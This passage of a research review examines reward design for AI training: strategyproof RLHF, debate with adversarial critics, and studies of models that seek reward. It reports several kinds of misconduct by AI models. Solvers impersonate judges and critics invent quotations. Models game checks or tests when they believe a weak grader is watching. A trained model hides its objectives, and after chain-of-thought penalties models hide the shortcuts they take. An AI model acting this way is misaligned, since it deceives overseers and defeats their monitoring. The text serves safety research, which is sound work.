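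Some raters may misreport their preferences on purpose. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse raters who care about the final policy and choose their labels to influence it. When preferences are averaged, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five raters want a model's caution set at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 on some scale. The average is 6, but the last rater can raise it to 10 by claiming to want 30. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. The rater does this by overstating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

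The median in the example is 5, and it stays at 5 however far above 5 the last rater's claim is. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property in a method that fits a separate reward to each rater's comparisons, takes the median of each component of those rewards, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible values. Under certain assumptions about the available policies and the data, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best policy for the group as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. Without such assumptions, any method that makes honesty every rater's best strategy can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction among *k* raters. A median also gives a lone honest dissenter little influence, so it would limit the influence of a deliberately opposed rater as well as a dishonest one.

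## Critics rewarded for opposing the model

A rater's dislike of a model's habits directly affects the reward. A hostile critic has less power because it argues against the model's work to a separate judge, and only the judge's verdict sets the reward. If the judge is neutral and can tell real faults from invented ones, the critic's hostility doesn't have to bias the reward, and the critic still has a reason to look for faults the judge would have missed.

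### One investigator or two advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) made the economic case for rewarding people for arguing one side. Courts already use this arrangement in trials, which are meant to find the truth even though each side's lawyers argue only for that side. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

A decision maker can choose A, choose B, or keep the status quo. Evidence for only one of A and B justifies choosing it. If there is evidence for both or for neither, the status quo is best. Investigating either one takes effort *K* and turns up evidence with probability *x*. A contract can't refer to the effort or the evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision.

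Suppose one investigator looks into both sides and gets a bonus *w* if the decision maker abandons the status quo. Once the investigator has found evidence for A, the bonus is safe, and finding evidence for B would lose it. Searching one side leads to a change with probability *x*, and searching both does so with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search is therefore worth the effort only if

$$x(1-2x)\,w \ge K$$

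When *x* is one half or more, no bonus is large enough. Paying for the status quo as well doesn't help, because the investigator could earn that payment by doing nothing.

Now suppose there are two advocates, and each gets a bonus only if its own side wins. An advocate for A no longer loses anything by the search for B, since somebody else is doing it, and the condition becomes

$$x(1-x)\,w \ge K$$

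With *K* = 1 and *x* = 0.4, the lone investigator needs a bonus of 12.5 and earns 6 on average for 2 units of effort. The advocates need a bonus of 4.17 each and together earn 2 on average, which just covers their effort. According to the abstract of a later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, partisans remain cheaper to hire than impartial agents when contracts also pay for the information provided.

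In Beniers and Dur's extension, the advocates work in turn, so the second advocate's pay can depend on what the first one found. If the first has found evidence for A, the second earns *K*/*x* for moving the decision back to the status quo. A critic that reads a finished solution is in the same position as this second advocate.

Applying the model of advocates to AI training is an extrapolation, and two of its assumptions matter a lot. It assumes that advocates can't forge or conceal evidence, whereas a language model can invent a flaw as easily as it can report one. It also assumes that the goal is better decisions rather than better work. A critic can improve the language model it opposes only indirectly, by making the reward follow quality more closely.

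### A solver and a critic before a weaker judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training experiment, was mainly about the judge. Its debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong one half the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did not require anyone to defend a wrong answer in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their setup, a solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic writes a short critique of it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right.

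The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, and learns from both. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training and solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it. Kenton and colleagues use this setup to imitate a future in which people or older models have to judge more capable models. They used the known right answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run where those answers set the reward.

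| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that training with the critic has the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The result with true answers comes from a single run.

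The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked than the two-point gain, which would be modest on its own for a more complicated training method. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many more updates with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising.

### Why the judge's accuracy is the lasting gain

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's accuracy during training. They measure accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong solutions and rejects *d*, it is

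$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70, and the correlation between correctness and acceptance is 0.52. The solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.94, but the correlation falls to 0.29. Being right now raises the chance of acceptance by only 15 percentage points, down from 52. The solver therefore has less incentive to get the mathematics right, and any trick that raises the chance of acceptance by more than 15 points helps it more than being right does.

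In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with the critic. In mathematics, a developer can use the known answers to see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. An AI judge is needed only when the answers aren't available, and then the developer can't tell where the peak is. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore worth more than the two points suggest.

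The solver trained without a critic used crude tricks, writing passages in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't use these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

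Slower training may explain part of the difference, because a solver that learns more slowly will also take longer to find tricks. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added the critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Training a solver alone at the reduced rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower training. It probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because the solver with a critic reached a higher peak and its late solutions were of a different kind.

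Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions. The solver hacked this judge faster than the original, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The other method required short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Competition between two solvers therefore wasn't enough to protect the judge, which needed a critic to point out errors.

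### What the critic learned to write

The critic learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the solver had really skipped or claims that it hadn't justified, and these objections convinced the judge. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which won an occasional vote but seldom a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

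The critic became adversarial even when its prompt told it not to be. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Another prompt instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. A critic that confirms a correct solution usually gets a reward close to zero, so training selected against following the default prompt, and a developer who wants a fair critic has to reward fairness.

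Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold or capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its accuracy fell faster than the standard judge's had.

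With the weakened judge, solver accuracy held up best when the solver could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critique. With a reply, accuracy nearly matched the level achieved with the standard judge and a critic. The replies were full of capitals and accusations, but the judge gave more weight to the mathematics. A reply made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing adequately.

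A further test used prompts instructing one or both players to mislead. A solver told to give wrong answers started with very low accuracy but climbed to about the usual peak, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. But a critic told to push the judge towards the wrong verdict kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training with the weakened judge, and the judge's accuracy suffered. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

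A solver can learn from a judge that accepts lies because training depends on the differences between the rewards for responses, not on their average. The same is true of a severe grader that uses a graded scale. The following rewards are invented.

| Solution | Judge alone | With an accurate critic | With a bluffing critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
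| Wrong, with a trick | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without a critic, the judge rewards the trick more than the right solution. The bluffing critic cuts the right solution's reward by nearly half, but it cuts the trick's reward even more, so the right solution gets the higher reward. Bluffs do harm when they work as well against right solutions as real objections do against wrong ones, because all three rewards are then close together.

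### Keeping the game balanced

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques got longer and longer, the judge was biased towards long texts, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. A solver that almost always loses learns little, because most of its solutions get the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless the developer restricts it. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a longer critique might have helped the judge in the cases it was least able to judge by itself.

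Two other variants, one whose rules allowed a draw and one whose critic was a fixed model, did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train along with the solver. This makes sense if a solver can learn once how to get past a fixed critic and then go back to persuading the judge. The evidence is thin, though, because the runs were preliminary and an experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite counts against their conclusion. That experiment imitated training by sampling many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

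A concurrent experiment with a similar design is an example of an unbalanced game. Its solver and critic were based on Qwen3-30B, and the judge in the main runs was a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emphatic language. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

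Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising, ending between the results of one-sided training and training on true answers. Opposition coincided with better work from the solver and worse judging, nearly the reverse of Kenton and colleagues' main result, where the accuracy gain was small and the judge held up well. The curves came from one random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the problems were easy for the models, and suspect that this is why the experimenters capped the solver's reasoning at 768 tokens. In both experiments the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not it was right, and whether it learned to be right or merely persuasive seems to have depended on how hard the judge was to fool.

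The balance can also fail because the judge is too hard to persuade. In two further runs, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true answers and kept the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It may therefore have been better at classifying solutions than at persuading the judge, which may be one reason why training with a critic levelled off at a lower level than training on true answers.

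### A critic whose objections are checked

A critic would gain nothing by raising false objections if someone verified each objection before rewarding the critic for it. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, does this for tasks where a response has to meet many requirements at once. For example, every claim in a biography should be true, and a program should work on every possible input. Checking every requirement is slow or impossible, so the critic names the one that the response is most likely to violate, and an outside validator checks only that one. If the validator finds a violation, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator, the model that wrote the response, gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

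Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if response *a* to prompt *s* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. A response is fully correct when the smallest *R* over all the requirements is 1. Searching for the smallest value directly would mean checking everything, so the critic κ learns to search for it while the generator π learns to leave nothing to find:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa}\,\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

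Suppose two biographies make 20 claims each, and one of them contains a single error. Checking one claim at random gives the error-free biography an average reward of 1 and the other 0.95. With a critic that always finds the error, the rewards are 1 and 0, so the difference between them is 20 times as large.

The critic should still miss some errors while the generator is weak, because the method trains the generator on pairs in which one response passed and another failed. Before training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 12 wrong claims in an eight-sentence biography, so a perfect critic would have failed nearly every response, leaving few such pairs.

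The main tests used biographies of 120 people for training and 50 others for evaluation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and eight sentences. FactTune-FS is an existing method that checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a reward model that doesn't check claims.

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
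| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping wrong claims. The number of right claims also rose slightly, so the model didn't become more accurate just by saying less. This looks like a real gain in quality, but FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, was both the validator in training and the grader of the final biographies. Any errors that FactScore misses would have been neither penalized in training nor counted in the results.

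The opposed critic's own contribution is harder to isolate, because checking every claim without an opponent worked almost as well. The critic clearly reduced the amount of checking, by a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies and 5.7 for eight-sentence ones. This reduction matters more for programs, where nobody can test every input. On programming tasks, the method reached the highest average scores on two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 53.2 and 56.6, with 9% of the training data. *RLAC* also reports that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues.

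Both players in this game are rewarded for winning, as in Kenton and colleagues' version, but the critic can win only if its criticism is correct. For biographies, the validator checks whether the claim appears in the text as well as whether it is true, so the critic gets no reward for an invented quotation. This makes the critic's evidence close to the unforgeable evidence in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Relying on a validator also limits the method to faults that a tool can confirm one at a time.

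### When a critic helps a weak judge

Where no validator exists, the judge has to do the checking, and not every judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair served as solver and critic, and the weaker one as judge. The study did not train any model on the verdicts. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the study tests whether criticism improves a judge, not whether hostility does.

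The baseline was consultancy, in which the solver argues for its solution and no critic responds. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs, where it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions that the judge rejected. Wrong solutions that the judge accepts are the errors that a policy can learn to exploit, so reducing them matters most for training.

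The critic helped only in the pairs where it was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge worked through the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument added nothing in any pair. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the critic is the better classifier, then using a single critique. They acknowledge that five pairs can't establish a general rule.

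A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics. The score in the table is the average of how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Solver and judge | Solution only | Solver argues | Solver and critic argue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
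| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

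In mathematics, the solver's arguments made every judge worse than it had been with the solution alone. Compared with consultancy, where only the solver argues, adding a critic improved the gpt-oss judge by more than six points, but this only returned it to its level without any arguments. The strongest Qwen pair gained 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the solution alone. On the logic puzzles and in programming, the stronger pairs still gained over the solution alone. A developer who wants a better judge should therefore first try leaving out the solver's arguments.

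The judges may also have checked less carefully than they seemed to. On one set of problems, the strongest Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the time the judge is likely just agreeing with the critic without checking. The earlier measurements of how often the judge did its own checking couldn't have revealed this, because they included only correct verdicts.

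A judge that accepts whatever the critic says will do well if the critic is honest, but in training, a critic rewarded for every rejection could easily exploit the same judge. A reader of the follow-up objected that a critic free to agree is part of a more elaborate grader rather than an adversary, and Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. For training, they plan a different reward, under which the two players compete only when they disagree, get no reward when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. The critic could then concede that a solution is right without being penalised.

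### Critics that are too mild or too harsh

A critic can go wrong even if it isn't rewarded for opposition. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics to comment on a fixed model's answers to school mathematics problems so that the model could revise them. The study tried three rewards for the critic. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness from the original answer to the revised one. The third was 1 if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

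The first two made the critic too mild. It rarely made the model abandon a right answer but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The first two predictably had the same effect, since they differ only by a constant for any given original answer. The third made the critic too harsh. It corrected more wrong answers but kept making the model abandon right ones.

An invented example shows how the reward affects how readily a critic objects. Suppose the critic has been told that 80% of the model's answers are right but can't tell which ones. When the critic objects, the model changes a right answer to a wrong one 30% of the time and corrects a wrong answer 40% of the time.

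| Reward | Critic approves everything | Critic objects to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any right final answer | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 for a correction, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The critic can follow either policy without evaluating the answer. Xi and colleagues found that, during training with each of these rewards, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

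Their remedy was to train the two skills in order. In the first stage, the critic was rewarded only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. The second stage kept that reward, added one for a right final answer, and penalised the critic for moving too far from what it had learned. With Qwen2.5-7B, performance improved by 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.7% on others. These are real gains in quality, not in resistance to hacking, because the rewards came from an answer key rather than a judge that could be persuaded. But the critic improved by becoming accurate, and the first stage needs known answers, which Kenton and colleagues deliberately did without.

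In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic for cooperating with the writer on writing tasks, which have no answer key. An AI judge used the first draft, the critique and the revision to score whether the critique had found a real weakness, whether the writer had followed it, and whether that part of the text had improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. When the writer and critic took turns learning, the writer's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, rose from 72.3 to 76.7.

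So a critic that keeps up with the model can help without opposing it. Kim and colleagues' critic isn't rewarded for inventing faults that the writer can't fix, but it may be rewarded for choosing faults that are easy to fix. Nothing in the setup rewards exposing a text that merely suits the AI judge. AI judges also graded the finished writing, so the higher scores don't show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

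## Models that act on beliefs about their reviewer

Kenton and colleagues' solver adapted to its judge over many rounds of scoring. An agent in an economic model doesn't need those rounds, because it already knows what the reviewer dislikes and plans for it before submitting anything. Some current AI models do something similar. In one evaluation, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of training) for a random odd number. Metadata next to the request, apparently there by mistake, described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

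*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader in some way and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scorer during a test or a monitor during everyday use. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two often occur together. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it can do this without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well if its grader is accurate.

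### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, points out that a reward-seeker and a model that just wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, a test has to make the grader's wishes conflict with somebody else's. Describing such a grader in the prompt isn't reliable, because a capable model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented the claim about the grader as true.

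Suppose the documents describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, and the model starts writing them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like list comprehensions too, or the documents may just have made them more familiar. To separate these explanations, the documents also describe an authority with the opposite preference: the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* wants a feature *f* and the authority *D* wants its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

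$$\text{Grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from an o3 training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. On three matters of coding style, the gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. So training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to any authority it read about.

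Another test measured honesty. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
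|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would benefit it. Anyone who tested it only in that situation would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model favours, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known leaning. They used two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On list comprehensions, the average gap was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood said had learned the hacking less strongly, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also trained three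 copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Højmark and colleagues consider mentions of a grader in a model's reasoning good evidence that reward-seeking exists, but think counting them is a poor way to measure it, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

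Counting statements can also overstate their influence, because some striking ones have little effect on what the model does. *Why do models task game* examines DeepSeek v4 Pro on a programming task with a faulty test, which the model could pass only by writing the wrong answer into its code. The model often decided to be honest and then added something like "But wait, I want to pass". When the experimenters resampled the reasoning from that point without the statement, cheating fell by about 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In other tasks, models gave misleading accounts of their work after reasoning that showed no intent to mislead, only a plan to summarise the work.

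### Objections to the measure

Some readers of Højmark and colleagues' work doubted that the o3 results would hold for a released model, since safety training might teach it to side with its developer. Safety training may reduce the tendency to side with the grader, but the released gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader by 33 points. The coding tests also require a model to believe that OpenAI's leadership has firm views about loops and quotation marks, which is odd enough to make the model less likely to follow the leadership's preferences. In the honesty test, the developer's demand is quite believable, yet the late checkpoint still sided with the grader.

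A more serious problem is that training on the documents creates a new model, while the conclusions are about the original one. The researchers acknowledge that they never compared the two broadly on unrelated tasks. They have also seen such training backfire. When they taught Kimi K2.5 that its developer would erase some of its abilities if it scored high on a benchmark, it sometimes concluded that this had already happened and did badly because it thought it wasn't clever enough. Comparing two copies should cancel the side effects they share, but some side effects may differ between them. The method may also stop working as models get better at noticing that a planted fact doesn't fit with what else they know.

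Another reader suggested that training strengthens whatever internal concepts help to earn reward, and that concepts such as tests and success criteria help in many tasks. This plausibly explains how reward-seeking arises, but it isn't really an objection to the measurement. It does raise the question of what the model wants, which we can't determine from the gap. A model might satisfy its grader as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and pursue some other aim later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead want reinforcement for each action, or want its developer to deploy it, regardless of the reward it gets.

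### Judging how strong the reviewer is

Economic agents adjust to what a reviewer can detect as well as to what it likes. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro, a released model, does the same. One task was to add an automatic check that blocks any commit (a saved set of code changes) if the code has type errors, then make a commit that passes. The code already had 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model didn't fix them and usually wrote a check that covered only the files in the current commit.

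The experimenters then added a warning that a grader would inspect the check. The model used fewer workarounds when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching program. With the pattern-matcher, it often wrote a check that covered every file but ran only if the commit included a Python file. Its reasoning shows that it did this because it guessed the program would just look for the right command. The model behaved much like Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's agency, which does the work its reviewer can see and skimps on the rest, except that the model worked out for itself what the reviewer would see.

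In a second task, the model had to make a web dashboard load faster without changing its appearance, while the automatic test for both was out of service. In 2 of 77 runs, it knowingly submitted a version that spoiled the appearance. The experimenters restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. A notice that the test was working again eliminated the cheating, while a notice that it was still out of service had little or no effect. This is good evidence that the model's belief about oversight caused the cheating in this case, though such cheating was rare.

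The faulty programming test gives more mixed evidence of how carefully the model calculates. DeepSeek cheated more when failing one of six tests meant no reward than when honest work still earned five sixths of the reward. A calculating agent would do the same, since cheating gained a full point in the first case and only a sixth of a point in the second. But as long as there was some partial reward, its size made no difference to how often DeepSeek cheated, and a calculating agent would almost certainly have taken the size into account.

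A model that changes its behavior when it sees a grader can be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Anthropic trained in August 2026 on the most flawed training tasks it could find. With no grader in view, Hacker Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as the ordinary model did. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

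Most current models are much better behaved than that. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, and several other developers' models had rates above 10%. But these rates don't measure reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that expected a test to penalise cheating would also score low.

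Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in a later model, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. At least in that experiment, thinking about the reviewer affected the look of the work more than its substance.

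### Errors a model had only read about

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to seek reward. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places and answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and, later, to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

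Reinforcing the 47 habits can't easily explain why the model also picked up the other five. Adding chocolate to a recipe and encouraging people to vote have nothing in common except that the documents listed both as things reward models score highly. The model must have connected the habits it was learning with the information about graders in the documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published the model. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used direct preference optimization on pairs of responses, one that exploited many of the errors and one that exploited few. They removed any example in which one of the five held-out errors was relevant. The training still made the model exploit the held-out errors more often. A version trained only to imitate the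 responses that exploited many errors generalised less well.

An automated interrogator could get the model to admit what it was doing before the concealment training, but almost never afterwards, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited various errors and when it read the documents describing them. This fits the idea of a single learned connection, but the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it is weak evidence by itself.

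Both experiments show that a model can exploit a reviewer's bias from a description alone. They can't show how often this happens, because the experimenters supplied the description and then rewarded the model for using it. Ordinary training data presumably contains plenty of text about the biases of reward models, such as favoring long responses and bold type, so a model could learn similar beliefs without anyone deliberately supplying them.

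### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

How bad this is depends on whether the share is of all shortcuts or of all attempts. If it is of all shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, 112 were silent. Afterwards there would be about 540, of which nearly 200 were silent. The penalty would then have reduced shortcuts overall but made silent ones about three quarters more common. If the share is of all attempts, silent shortcuts more than tripled. Either way, someone reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the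 increase in silent shortcuts.

OpenAI researchers had earlier produced the effect deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This was easy at first because the reasoning often contained the words "Let's hack". Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* recounts that when the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention. In one example, it listed several possible strategies without mentioning that it meant to cheat.

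The model behaves much like Che and Kartik's adviser. The adviser hides a finding because the decision maker would act on it, and the model leaves out a remark because the remark lowers its reward. Both leave the person they report to knowing less. Unlike the adviser, who has to predict the decision maker's reaction, the model doesn't have to predict anything.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and mentioning a shortcut takes off 0.8. A group of four responses contains one of each kind:

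| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −1.21 |
| Honest attempt that succeeds | 1 | +0.99 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.2 | −0.77 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.99 |

Training reinforces a shortcut that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning exactly as much as it reinforces an honest success. For this to happen, the model only has to take such a shortcut occasionally, as Google's model already did before the penalty. The model doesn't have to know that anyone reads its reasoning.

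*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* generalises the point. In one of its examples, a model had to keep track of coin flips, but a penalty on length conflicted with the need to write down each step. The model resorted to abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. These hid its reasoning as effectively as a deliberate cover-up would have, although the only pressure behind them was to save words. Rewards that didn't conflict with the task in this way left the reasoning readable.

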